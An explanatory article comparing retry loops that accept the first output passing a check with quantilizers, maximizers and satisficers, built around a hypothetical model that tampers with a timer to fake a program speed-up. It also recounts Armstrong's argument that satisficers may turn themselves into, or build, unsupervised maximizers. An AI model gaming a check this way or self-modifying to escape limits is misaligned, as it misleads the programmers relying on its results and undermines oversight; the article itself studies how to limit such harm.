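# Accepting the first output above a threshold compared with quantilization

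## Four ways to choose an output

First-accepted sampling is a procedure for getting one usable output from a source whose outputs vary in quality. A program draws an output, tests it, and returns it if it passes. If it fails, the program discards it and draws again. Software that calls a language model often uses this kind of loop. Quantilization is a proposal from AI safety research for limiting the damage an AI system can do when the goal it is given leaves something out. A quantilizer ranks the outputs that a trusted source might produce and returns one at random from the top few per cent.

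The two procedures come from different fields and were developed for different reasons, but they are equivalent in some circumstances. This matters because the quantilizer has a mathematical guarantee about harm, and a retry loop that accepts the first output above a threshold is very easy to build. Both are easier to understand alongside two older rules: take the option with the highest score, or take any option that is good enough.

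### What a score leaves out

A score is a number that stands in for what someone wants from an output, such as the running time of a piece of software or the money a trading strategy earns. It rarely captures everything the person wants. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of safe AI, gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, an agent has the task of winning money in the stock market, and its goal includes nothing about market crashes. If the most profitable strategy happens to cause a crash, the agent has no reason to avoid it. In the second, a system for curing cancer lowers cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common.

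A gap of this sort does little damage when the options are ordinary, since few ordinary trades crash a market. It does more damage when someone searches for the highest score, because the search favours options that gain points by doing something the score ignores. The harder the search, the more it favours them. People often call this effect Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, a reader's comment on *When to use quantilization*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that when teachers' pay depends on their students' test results, teaching to the test raises the results but lowers the quality of the teaching.

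The post writes the true value of an action as the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it cannot. In the setting for which quantilizers were first described, the implicit reward is never positive, so it can only lower the true value. It is more convenient to reverse its sign and call the result the *hidden harm* of an output, written c, which is zero or more and is not included in the score. A profitable trade has zero hidden harm if it leaves the market intact, but a large hidden harm if it causes a crash, even though its score may be excellent.

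The *base distribution*, P, gives the probability of each output before any selection. For a language model, P is the distribution of answers the model would give if asked the same prompt many times with the same settings. MIRI's announcement suggests another candidate, a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The *base harm* is the expected hidden harm of a single unselected draw from P. There is some reason to hope that the base harm is low when P is built from human behaviour. *When to use quantilization* argues that a person who writes a reward function may forget many possible failures, but should not forget the mistakes they make all the time. The forgotten failures would then mostly be rare ones.

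A *check* marks each output as pass or fail. Often it compares a score with a *threshold*, for example by accepting a program if it runs at least twice as fast as before. The outputs the check accepts make up its *pass region*, and the *pass rate*, α, is the probability that one draw from P lands there. If one answer in fifty passes, α is 0.02. An output that passes without doing what the user wanted is a *false positive*. It is also an *exploit* if it passes by taking advantage of a flaw in the check.

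### The maximizer and the satisficer

A *maximizer* returns the option with the highest score (written argmax in mathematics). The rule has no single inventor, and economists had long built theories on it when Herbert Simon criticized it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon was criticizing the idea of "economic man", an imaginary chooser who knows his alternatives, has stable preferences, and can compute which alternative best satisfies them. AI researchers use a similar model of an ideal agent, which usually maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

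Simon's doubts went back twenty years, to a study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that the two agencies that ran the playgrounds together kept disagreeing about how to divide money between maintenance and supervising play. According to his textbooks, the managers should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. The managers couldn't do this because nobody had a formula connecting dollars to results, and each manager had his own idea of what a playground was for.

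Simon replaced the maximizer with a chooser who has an *aspiration level*, a threshold that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. His example in 1955 was a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. One of his answers was that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. The seller could work out the best price to hold out for on each day only if he had nearly complete information about future offers. Without it, he starts high, watches what people offer, and adjusts his price. Simon called this way of choosing *satisficing*, an idea that Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) date to 1955 in *Satisficing*, a survey of the research that followed.

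In AI safety, a *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option whose score reaches a set threshold. The definition does not specify which acceptable option the agent will take.

Simon recommended the rule because it saves computation. He estimated that, from the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. A player looking only for a clearly good move could get by with examining fewer than 100 of them. Simon did not give up maximizing because of the risk that the score might be wrong and the best-scoring option might therefore be the worst one to take.

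### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, started from that risk when she introduced the quantilizer in 2015. Her paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", appears among AAAI's workshop papers on *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution P, a score and a fraction q. It ranks the outputs by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones, stopping when their combined probability under P reaches q. Then it returns one of them at random, with chances proportional to their probabilities under P. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates P. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximizer.

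Unlike a maximizer with a lower target, a quantilizer chooses at random, so it can make an output that is very rare under P more likely only up to a limit, whatever the output's score. This limit gives Taylor's guarantee that the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of using the base distribution, or ten times for a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, and both rules stop short of the best available score. But the guarantee depends on a base distribution, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't include.

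### The retry loop

A *first-accepted sampler* draws independently from the base distribution until an output passes the check, and returns that output. Simon's house seller does something close to this when he takes the first offer above his price. The method's use with language models comes from engineering practice. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call it resampling and explain that it is appealing because a program can keep generating solutions until one is right, so a weak model with enough attempts might match a stronger one.

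In the standard case, a script asks the model for new code until the code passes a set of unit tests, which are short automated tests that run a piece of code and confirm that it gives the expected results. Stroebl and colleagues list many other checks from the research literature. In mathematics, a proof checker can test the output. A second language model can judge the answer to a question or compare a response with a checklist. In one travel-planning system, critic agents verify that a proposed trip meets constraints fixed in advance. Developers also use such loops to collect training data for reasoning models, keeping the accepted outputs as examples.

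These checks differ widely in reliability. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is correct. Unit tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive, and a model used as a judge can be wrong, so both produce false positives.

First-accepted sampling is easy to confuse with ranking and revision. In ranking, a program generates a batch of outputs and keeps the best, whereas a first-accepted sampler checks each output separately and never compares two of them. Many coding tools use revision: when a test fails, they show the model the error message and ask for a repair. The next attempt then comes from a distribution that depends on the failure, but a first-accepted sampler sends the same prompt every time.

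### A program to speed up

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to make a slow program faster. The score is the speed-up that a timer reports, which is the old running time divided by the new one. Most of the model's attempts achieve little, and a few are good. Very occasionally, the model writes code that tampers with the timer, so the program appears to finish almost instantly but runs no faster than before. The frequencies below are made-up round numbers.

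| What one draw contains | How often |
|---|---|
| An honest speed-up of at least 1.2x | 1 in 10 |
| An honest speed-up of at least 2x | 1 in 10,000 |
| An honest speed-up of at least 4x | 1 in a million |
| An honest speed-up of at least 8x | 1 in 100 million |
| Tampering with the timer, which passes any threshold | 1 in a million |

Each row for honest programs also counts the faster honest programs in the rows below it. Suppose a tampered program has a hidden harm of 1 and every other program has a hidden harm of 0. The base harm is then one in a million, so a programmer who took the model's first answer, whatever it was, would almost never get a program with the exploit.

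A maximizer that searches everything the model could write returns the tampered program, because its false reading scores higher than any honest result. The model hardly ever writes such a program, but the maximizer would return it even if it were a thousand times rarer.

A satisficer with a threshold of 2x may return a legitimate program that doubles the speed, a legitimate program that is even faster, or the tampered one. All of them meet the threshold, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which one it returns.

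A quantilizer with q set to 1 in 10,000 picks at random from the top 1 in 10,000 outputs, which is 100 programs in a million typical draws. The tampered program ranks first, and the other 99 are legitimate programs at least twice as fast as the original, so the quantilizer returns a legitimate program 99 times in 100. A more cautious quantilizer, with q set to 1 in 10, would return the tampered program only once in 100,000 uses, but most of the time the speedup would be closer to 1.2x than 2x.

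The first-accepted sampler returns the first draw that passes a threshold of 2x, without ranking the draws. Of the same million draws, about 101 would pass, 100 of them honest and one tampered. The sampler therefore needs about 9,900 attempts on average to find an output that passes, and that output is honest 100 times in 101. This is nearly the same result as the quantilizer's, and the sampler takes only a few lines of code, with no quantile or estimate of harm.

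The programmer might reasonably want more than 2x. With the threshold at 8x and everything else unchanged, about one honest program and 100 tampered ones pass in every 100 million draws, so the loop returns a tampered one about 99 times in 100. When does a retry loop share the quantilizer's protection, and what removes it?

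## The distribution a retry loop samples from

Whether a retry loop shares the quantilizer's protection depends on how often it returns each output compared with the base distribution P. A short calculation gives these frequencies exactly if each draw comes independently from the same P, the check always gives the same result for the same output, some outputs can pass, and the program keeps drawing until one does.

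### Adding up the draws

Take one particular output, y, that passes the check. The loop returns y on the first draw with probability P(y). For it to return y on the second draw, the first must fail, which has probability 1 − α, and the second must produce y. In general, the first k − 1 draws must all fail and draw k must produce y. Since the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

Pr(stop at draw k and return y) = (1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ P(y)

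The loop could stop at any k, so the total probability of returning y is the sum over all of them:

P(y) × [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] = P(y)/α

Suppose a single draw from the base distribution P passes the check with probability α. The loop returns a passing output y on the first draw with probability P(y), on the second with probability (1 − α)P(y), and so on. These probabilities form a geometric series that adds up to P(y)/α. The loop never returns an output that fails. It therefore samples from P conditioned on passing, which is the base distribution with the failing outputs removed and the rest scaled up until their probabilities add to 1. If one draw in fifty passes, the loop is 50 times as likely as a single draw to return any given passing output.

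The calculation also gives the distribution of the number of draws, which is geometric. The loop stops at draw k with probability (1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ α, and the mean is 1/α draws. For a pass rate of 0.02 the mean is 50, but just over half of all runs finish within 35 draws, and about one in twenty needs more than 148. An answer that passes at draw 148 comes from the same distribution as one that passes at draw 1, because the probability of stopping at draw k with output y is the product of a term that depends only on k and a term that depends only on y.

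Statisticians call this kind of procedure rejection sampling. Exact rejection sampling usually needs an upper bound on how much likelier any output is under the target distribution than under the source. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues point out in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) that this bound is often hard or impossible to find. With a pass/fail check, the program doesn't need the bound, α or the probability of any output, because it keeps a draw exactly when the draw passes.

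### How far the loop moves from the base

Every output in the pass region has a density ratio of 1/α, and every other output has a density ratio of zero, so filtering doesn't change the relative odds of the passing outputs. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two sentences about where people first grew potatoes. If a model is 100 times more likely to write "South America" than "Africa", and both sentences pass the check, "South America" is still 100 times more likely after filtering.

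The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs of the selected distribution. For the loop that ratio is always 1/α, so the divergence from the base is exactly log(1/α), or about 3.9 for a pass rate of 0.02 with natural logarithms. Kim and colleagues also prove that no other distribution that always passes is closer to the base. For any distribution R inside the pass region,

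KL(R ‖ P) = KL(R ‖ loop) + log(1/α)

and the first term on the right is zero only when R is the loop's own distribution. Another measure gives the same number without the logarithm. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much the errors of a scoring model can cost, and their result depends on a "coverage" coefficient, which is the average density ratio. For the loop, this is 1/α.

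Kim and colleagues measured α in two experiments. In the first, the language model Gemma-2B wrote 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) without a prompt, and a sample passed if it contained the string "amazing". About 2,300 of roughly a million samples passed, a rate of 0.0023, so a retry loop would need about 435 draws on average. In the second, GPT-2 continued stories with gloomy openings, and a story passed if an emotion classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for joy. The pass rate was 0.005.

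Other samplers can produce only passing texts and still have a different distribution from the retry loop's. Kim and colleagues tested one that generates 29 tokens freely and, if "amazing" has not appeared, adds it as the last token. The KL divergence between the loop's distribution and this sampler's was 6.06. They also trained a model to produce passing texts more often and ran a retry loop on it. The divergence between the original loop's distribution and this new loop's was 0.633.

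Asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt had a different drawback, because the texts tended to use the word early and stay generic. A hint in the prompt also changes P itself. The loop then samples from the new P restricted to passes, and the ratio of 1/α is relative to the new P. A programmer who adds "make it at least four times faster" to the prompt will probably see more passes. But tampering may also be more common under the new prompt, and a low base harm measured under the old prompt wouldn't rule that out.

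### The quantilizer with the same fraction

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's definition of a quantilizer with an explicit cut-off, M_q. This is the lowest score that an output drawn from P exceeds with probability at most q. The definition has three cases:

- An output that scores above M_q has probability P(y)/q.
- An output that scores below M_q has probability zero.
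- Outputs that score exactly M_q receive whatever probability remains, so that the total is 1.

No output ever gets more than P(y)/q, which is the cap behind Taylor's guarantee.

Suppose a check accepts every output that scores at least t, and let q equal its pass rate, α. The accepted outputs are then the quantilizer's top q fraction, because their combined probability is α and every other output scores lower. The quantilizer therefore samples only from the accepted outputs and returns each one with probability P(y)/α. The retry loop returns each output with the same probability, so the two methods can't be distinguished by their outputs.

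Kolb's research proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, uses the same identity to train agents that optimize less aggressively. Kolb proposes sampling behaviour from a trusted reference policy, conditional on its total reward being at least β. For any β, this defines a quantilizer whose fraction is the probability that the reference policy reaches β. If β is the highest reward available, the agent is a maximizer.

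Kolb adds that the match is exact only when the agent fully controls the outcome. Taylor's quantilizer ranks options by their expected score, whereas a check on one measured score also lets some options pass by luck. For example, if a timer gives a slightly different reading on each run, a program close to the threshold will pass on some runs and fail on others. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a paper on getting language models to simulate fair coin flips, includes a derivation that covers such cases. If output y passes with probability A(y), the loop returns it with probability P(y)A(y)/α. The density ratio is then A(y)/α, which still cannot exceed 1/α, but the loop no longer has a sharp cut-off and is not exactly a quantilizer.

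### When many outputs have the same score

The third case in the definition matters a great deal for a pass/fail check. Such a check gives every output one of two scores, so the quantilizer's cut-off falls within a large group of tied outputs unless q equals α or 1.

A quantilizer can split a tied group by either of two rules. Carey notes that Taylor's paper allows any order among options with the same score, so the quantilizer takes options in that order until it has used up its fraction. The other rule shares the remaining probability across the whole group in proportion to P. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes this second rule in its definition of a quantilizer. The table compares the two rules for a check with a pass rate of 0.02.

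| q | Ties shared in proportion to P | Ties in an arbitrary order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Every passing output, at 50 times its base frequency | Half of the passing outputs by probability, at 100 times their base frequency, and never the other half |
| 0.02 | Every passing output, at 50 times its base frequency | The same |
| 0.10 | A passing output one time in five, otherwise any failing output | A passing output one time in five, otherwise one from an arbitrary set of failing outputs |

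When q is at most α, the top fraction lies entirely inside the pass region. The proportional rule then gives each passing output y probability P(y)/α, which doesn't depend on q. The retry loop therefore samples from the same distribution as the quantilizer for every such q.

A quantilizer that uses an arbitrary order can do much worse than a retry loop. In the speed-up example, a pass/fail check at 2x accepts about 101 programs in a million, one of them tampered. If q is one in a million and the order happens to put the tampered program first, that program fills the whole fraction and the quantilizer returns it every time. This doesn't violate the cap of P(y)/q, which is 1 for a program with a base frequency of one in a million. A retry loop with the same check returns the tampered program in about one of every 101 runs.

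When q is above α, the passing outputs cannot fill the quantilizer's fraction. Each one gets probability P(y)/q, for a total of α/q, and failing outputs make up the rest. A quantilizer with q at 0.10 therefore returns a failure four times in five under either rule. The retry loop never returns a failure, however rare a pass is, and no setting of the check makes it behave like that quantilizer. Kolb calls the version with a threshold "slightly restrictive" compared with quantilization. One reason is that a threshold can't split a group of outputs with equal scores, so it can produce only some values of q.

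### A fixed cut-off or a fixed fraction

Every retry loop that meets the assumptions is a quantilizer for some fraction q, but the programmer chooses the cut-off score rather than q. The value of q then depends on how often the model's outputs score above the cut-off. Someone building a quantilizer chooses q directly, and the distribution of scores determines the cut-off.

In the speed-up example, where the score is the timer's reading, a quantilizer with q set to 0.01 picks from the top 10,000 programs in every million. One of these is the tampered program, and about 100 are honest programs that at least double the speed. If one attempt in 100 reaches 1.5x, the other 9,899 or so are honest programs that run between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as the original. The programmer gets a modest improvement about 99 times in 100 and a tampered program once in 10,000 uses.

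A retry loop that requires a 4x speedup accepts two programs in a million, one honest and one tampered. It needs 500,000 draws on average and returns the tampered program half the time. Its output has the same distribution as a quantilizer's with q = 0.000002. Few people would choose such a small q on purpose, but asking for a program that is "at least four times faster" sounds ordinary.

The two methods also respond differently to a new task. If the next program is already well tuned, every honest speed-up might be ten times rarer while tampering stays as common as before. With q still at 0.01, the quantilizer's cut-off falls from 1.5x to about 1.2x, because only one program in 100 now reaches 1.2x. The loop's threshold stays at 4x, but its pass rate drops from 2 in a million to 1.1 in a million, and most of the programs that pass are now tampered.

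Real systems use both designs. In one experiment, Carey took 3,835 recorded attempts at steering a simulated hopping robot, ranked them by a flawed score, and trained a network to imitate the top fraction, q. A q of 0.01 leaves about 38 recordings, whatever their scores. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used a fixed cut-off instead. They drew up to four continuations of a text, stopping when a classifier gave one a toxicity score below 0.01.

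The effect of this cut-off depended on the prompt. A second classifier was used to measure how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The filter reduced this rate from 44 to 5 per cent for harmless prompts and from 87 to 31 per cent for toxic ones. Toxic prompts presumably produced fewer continuations below the cut-off, so the loop ran out of attempts more often. But Welbl and colleagues do not report pass rates for the two groups, and some of the remaining toxicity may reflect disagreement between the two classifiers.

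Authors use the word "quantilizer" for more than one design. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states of their environment. Its "quantilising agent" explores every state, then picks one uniformly at random from those where the observed reward is at least δ, so it uses a fixed cut-off and a uniform base distribution. To get a guarantee for the simplest version, the paper assumes that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states reach the cut-off. Under this assumption, the cut-off also sets a minimum fraction of states to pick from, which is a tenth for a cut-off of 0.9. Nothing similar holds for the speed-up timer, where a cut-off that sounds moderate can leave two programs in a million.

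A fixed cut-off can also exclude every possible output. The top 1 per cent of a distribution always contains something, but there may be no way to make a program eight times faster. In that case, the paper's more general agent returns the message "Failed because δ too high", while a retry loop with no attempt limit keeps running.

### A cut-off measured from the best score

An early variant of the quantilizer chooses among all actions whose score is within n per cent of the best achievable score, rather than among the top n per cent of actions. Like a retry loop, it uses a score threshold, but it sets that threshold relative to the best achievable score.

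The argument for the variant starts from two ways an ordinary quantilizer can fail. If n is too large, the top n per cent includes many mediocre actions. If n is too small, only extreme actions remain, and all of them may do serious hidden harm. The variant accepts only actions that score nearly as well as the best, so it is less likely to let in mediocre actions but more likely to be left with only harmful ones. Neither design helps when every high-scoring action is harmful, which would mean that the score was a very bad choice.

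The speed-up example falls into the second trap because the exploit sets the best score. Suppose the tampered timer reports a speed-up of 1,000x. An agent that accepts anything within 10 per cent of the best score needs a reading of at least 900x. For practical purposes, only the tampered program has one, so the agent would return it nearly every time. A loop with a 4x bar returns it half the time, and a quantilizer with q at 0.01 returns it once in 10,000 uses.

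The variant works better if the score has a ceiling that safe actions can easily reach. One suggestion is to ask an agent for a single paperclip, cap its utility at one, and leave basic machinery for melting and shaping steel within reach. There should then be many safe ways to get the maximum score, and a random choice among the top scorers would probably be one of them. A programmer could cap the timer score in the same way by counting any reading above 2x as 2x. The best score is then 2x, and "within 10 per cent" means 1.8x or more. With P as the base distribution, this is the same as a retry loop with a threshold of 1.8x.

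### Making a retry loop keep its fraction

A retry loop can also keep q constant if the programmer sets the threshold by sampling first. One way to build a quantilizer today is to start with a model whose ordinary outputs seem safe, such as a language model or a system trained to imitate people. The programmer draws a batch of outputs, scores them, and estimates the score at the chosen percentile. The program then draws again and rejects every output below that score.

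For the slow program and a q of 0.01, the programmer might time 10,000 attempts and find that the hundredth-best reading is 1.5x. A retry loop with a 1.5x threshold then needs about 100 more attempts for each program it returns. The batch has a 1 per cent chance of containing a tampered program, and a single one would shift the hundredth-best reading by only one place.

The error in the estimate depends on how many readings lie above the threshold. With about 100, the true pass rate will typically be within about 10% of the intended 0.01. A batch of 1,000 leaves only about ten, and the typical error is closer to 30%. Smaller fractions therefore need larger batches. To place a threshold for the top two programs in a million with 100 readings above it, the programmer would have to time 50 million attempts. Drawing N outputs and keeping the best is simpler and needs no percentile, though it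 only approximates a quantilizer.

The percentile applies only to one prompt and one model. If the programmer keeps the 1.5x bar for the next program, the loop has a fixed cut-off again, and its pass rate could be anything.

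## How the retry loop differs from a satisficer

Unlike a retry loop with a fixed threshold, Simon's satisficer can adapt to a new task because its aspiration level can change. Simon also described how a satisficer comes across its options, which the definition used in AI safety omits.

### Simon's search rule

Simon scored satisfactory outcomes 1 and unsatisfactory ones 0, as a pass/fail check does. Most theories of rational choice assumed that people evaluate every alternative before picking one. Simon observed that people often examine alternatives one after another, and proposed that they take the first satisfactory one they find.

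A satisficer takes the first satisfactory option it finds, so predicting its choice requires knowing the order of its search. A house seller receives offers in a definite sequence, which determines which satisfactory offer comes first. A chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without looking for another. Simon thought it would be very hard to predict which mate the player would choose if the position contained several, because no theory predicted the order in which people examine their options. A retry loop is closer to the house sale because random draws from P set the order, so each passing output y has a known probability, P(y)/α, of coming first.

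Simon expected the aspiration level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find, so repeated failure would lower the level until something qualifies. He also described people responding to failure by looking for alternatives outside the set considered so far, a response he associated with more persistent choosers. When he gave students and friends a problem in which the pay-off depended heavily on an uncertain event, they were extremely reluctant to stick to the permitted choices and tried to invent safer ones.

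When a retry loop keeps failing to find an output that passes, lowering the threshold or widening the search can end the failures. Lowering the threshold raises the pass rate without changing P, the distribution the outputs are drawn from. Widening the search means rewriting the prompt or making the model's sampling more random, which changes P and possibly the base harm.

### Lowering the threshold after failures

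Suppose the programmer with the slow program starts the loop with a threshold of 8x and lowers it after every 100 failures, to 4x, 2x, 1.5x and 1.2x. The table uses the same made-up frequencies as before, in which one honest program in 100 reaches 1.5x.

| Threshold | Pass rate | Share of runs that end here |
|---|---|---|
| 8x | About 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4x | 2 in a million | 2 in 10,000 |
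| 2x | 101 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| 1.5x | 1 in 100 | 63 in 100 |
| 1.2x | 1 in 10 | 36 in 100 |

The average run takes about 366 draws. The tampered program passes at every threshold, so each draw adds a one-in-a-million chance of returning it, and the loop returns it about once in 2,700 runs. A loop with its threshold fixed at 4x returns it half the time. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 returns it once in 10,000 uses.

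The same reasoning works for any output y. The loop returns y with probability P(y) multiplied by the average number of draws it makes while y would pass, so the density ratio can't exceed the average number of draws per run. With a fixed threshold, that average is 1/α, the ratio derived earlier.

A loop that lowers its threshold after every 100 failed attempts tends to stop at a threshold that about one output in 100 passes. If honest speed-ups become ten times rarer, the most common stopping threshold drops from 1.5x to 1.2x, as does the cut-off of a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the loop accept roughly a fixed fraction of outputs instead of applying a fixed cut-off as a satisficer does.

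The retry loop only roughly matches a satisficer, partly because of where its search begins. About 300 of the 366 draws are at 2x or above, where hardly any honest program passes but the tampered one would. Starting at 2x would shorten the average run to about 166 draws and cut the risk by more than half. Simon's house seller loses only time by starting with a high price, but starting high in a retry loop with a flawed check also gives the exploit more chances to appear.

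### What the definition leaves open

The AI safety definition of a satisficer keeps the aspiration level but omits the search. If any option reaches that level, the highest-scoring option does too, so a maximizer's choice satisfices whenever the level is attainable.

A satisficer needs a further rule to choose among the acceptable options. It could take the first one it meets, the safest one, or the one with the highest score. Maximizers also need a rule for breaking ties, but ties for first place are rare, while a huge number of options may pass a moderate threshold.

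### Satisficers that build maximizers

The missing rule matters more when an agent can change itself or build other agents. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that wants an expected score of at least some target. Let U be the score and E the expected value. His argument starts from an inequality:

E(U, if an agent maximizing U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisficing U exists)

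The inequality holds because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes takes another. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to that agent. This may be simpler for an agent that can easily rewrite its own code. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless very well-made rules forbid every version of this self-modification.

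The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, not that a satisficer would prefer it. Several readers pointed this out, arguing that an agent that already expects to meet its target has no reason to change and might well stay as it is. The reply in the discussion was that carrying on as before often won't meet the target, while the act of becoming a maximizer might be enough to meet it.

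A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which the rewrite is necessary. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. She would expect nine if she were a maximizer, because she would refuse the offer and get ten. She can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer or by committing in advance to a plan of refusing the nine. Armstrong took the second option as further support, since an agent that commits to whole plans would behave like a maximizer here without any rewriting.

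The example depends on where the score is capped. If Sally counts any prize above nine as nine, she expects 8.5 under either rule and has no reason to change. This version of her also rejects absurd gambles, such as a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips. But she maximizes the capped score, so she is already a maximizer. Armstrong agreed that the two definitions lead to different behavior and thought the remaining dispute was about words.

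A satisficer that can't alter its own code might build a maximizer instead. One reader worried that this maximizer could keep gathering resources unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its target. MIRI presents this version of the objection in its summary of Taylor's paper, and grants that maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice.

### How a base distribution answers the objection

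According to MIRI, Taylor replied that maximizing may be a poor way to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximizer is "bizarre" under the base distribution, a quantilizer will avoid doing so even when the maximizer would score higher.

Suppose a single draw from P builds a maximizer with probability m, and every such output passes. A retry loop with pass rate α then returns such an output with probability m/α. If m is one in a billion and α is 0.02, that happens once in 20 million runs. The maximizer's high score doesn't raise this probability, because the loop checks only whether an output passes. A bare satisficer has no P, so no similar calculation is possible for it. The loop's protection weakens as the pass rate falls, and at a pass rate of one in a million the same m gives one run in a thousand.

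The reply fails when building a maximizer is common under P. Programmers often write tuning scripts that try thousands of settings and keep the fastest. Suppose one answer in 50 to the speed-up prompt is such a script, and half of these scripts find settings with a measured speedup above 2x. Then a million answers include about 10,000 passing scripts and the 101 other programs that pass, so the loop returns a script 99 times in 100.

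Its density ratio is about 99, far below the 500,000 for the loop with a 4x threshold, so the problem comes from the base distribution. A tuning script is a much weaker maximizer than the one Armstrong had in mind, but it has the same flaw on a small scale. If one setting makes the program skip part of its work, the script will find and keep that setting, even if the model would almost never have written the shortcut itself.

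### When every pass has the top score

With a pass/fail check, you can't tell a satisficer from a maximizer by their scores. Every passing output scores 1, the highest possible score, so every output in the pass region is both good enough and best. A comment on Armstrong's post makes the general point that accepting anything above a level is the same as maximizing a score that is 1 above the level and 0 below it.

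For an agent that can search everything the model could write, replacing "find the fastest program" with "find a program that passes at 2x" makes the request less specific, though the programmer may feel it has become modest. The tampered program is no longer the only best answer, but it is still one of them, and so is any exploit too rare for the model to write in practice. The check does not rank an honest program above these.

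Like a satisficer, the retry loop returns an output that passes the check, but it is more likely to return outputs that are common under P, so it nearly always returns an honest program at 2x. Only this base distribution separates the loop from an unrestricted maximizer of the check. A maximizer that broke ties at random in proportion to P would be just as safe, because it would sample from the same distribution as the loop.

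A noisy check breaks the equivalence, to the maximizer's disadvantage. Suppose an honest program close to the threshold passes seven runs in ten, while a program that tampers with the timer passes every time. A maximizer of the chance of passing must reject the honest program for one that is certain to pass, such as the one that tampers. The retry loop increases the tampering program's frequency relative to the honest one by a factor of only 10/7 over their base frequencies.

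### Aspiration-based designs

Another way to fill the gap is to specify which acceptable option the agent should prefer. The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goals are constraints, called aspirations, instead of quantities to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents an algorithm for tasks that take several steps.

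The user names one or more measured quantities and a range of acceptable values for their expected totals. For example, the user might ask for ten oranges or apples, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. In 1955, Simon similarly suggested that someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness could set a separate aspiration level for each.

With a single quantity, the algorithm works roughly as follows. Suppose the target is an expected total of 10. The agent picks a candidate action by any criterion and finds that it leads to an expected total of at least 12. It then picks a counteracting action that leads to at most 4. The agent takes the first action with probability 3/4 and then aims for 12, or takes the second with probability 1/4 and then aims for 4, so the average is exactly 10. It carries the new target into the next step and repeats the procedure. If the original target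 was attainable and the agent's model of the world is right, the expected total matches the user's target.

The free choice of candidate leaves room for safety. Heitzig (2024), in *Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, adds criteria for choosing the candidate actions and widens the target from a single value to an interval. Dima and colleagues suggest several such criteria:

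- a low variance in the total, since a wild gamble can have an acceptable average;
- a low "disordering potential", meaning that the agent avoids states from which it could make the future very unpredictable;
- a small KL divergence from a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

The default policy serves much the same purpose as P in a quantilizer. But a quantilizer caps the density ratio of every option, whereas a KL penalty applies only to an average. The paper advises against minimizing any of these criteria outright, because that would bring back the dangers of optimization. It recommends choosing actions at random, with higher probability for those with better safety scores.

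Dima and colleagues object to quantilizers partly because ranking by a single number is too restrictive for many tasks. A plain satisficer has only a lower limit, so its acceptable range extends up to the maximum. Their algorithm can start with the same range but may narrow it at later steps, and so avoid maximizing in more situations. They consider a random choice among adequate actions useful in itself, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. The project's designers doubt that random choice is enough, because unsafe ways of reaching a goal may not be rare. Ranking whole policies also becomes impractical as the number of states grows, so the algorithm plans one step at a time.

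These objections apply to a retry loop whenever exploits are common under P. There is still little evidence that explicit criteria would do better. The paper's experiments measure computing effort in small random environments and do not test whether the criteria reduce harm.

A programmer can add a criterion to a retry loop's check, such as accepting only programs that change fewer than 20 lines. Suppose this keeps 10 of the 100 honest programs that pass at 2x in every million draws. The new rule rejects the tampered program if it changes 20 or more lines, but if it changes only one, it still passes, and the loop returns it once in 11 runs instead of once in 101.

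## The bound on expected harm and what it requires

With or without the 20-line rule, the risk of getting the tampered program equals the base harm, one in a million, divided by the pass rate. No check with the same pass rate could result in a higher risk.

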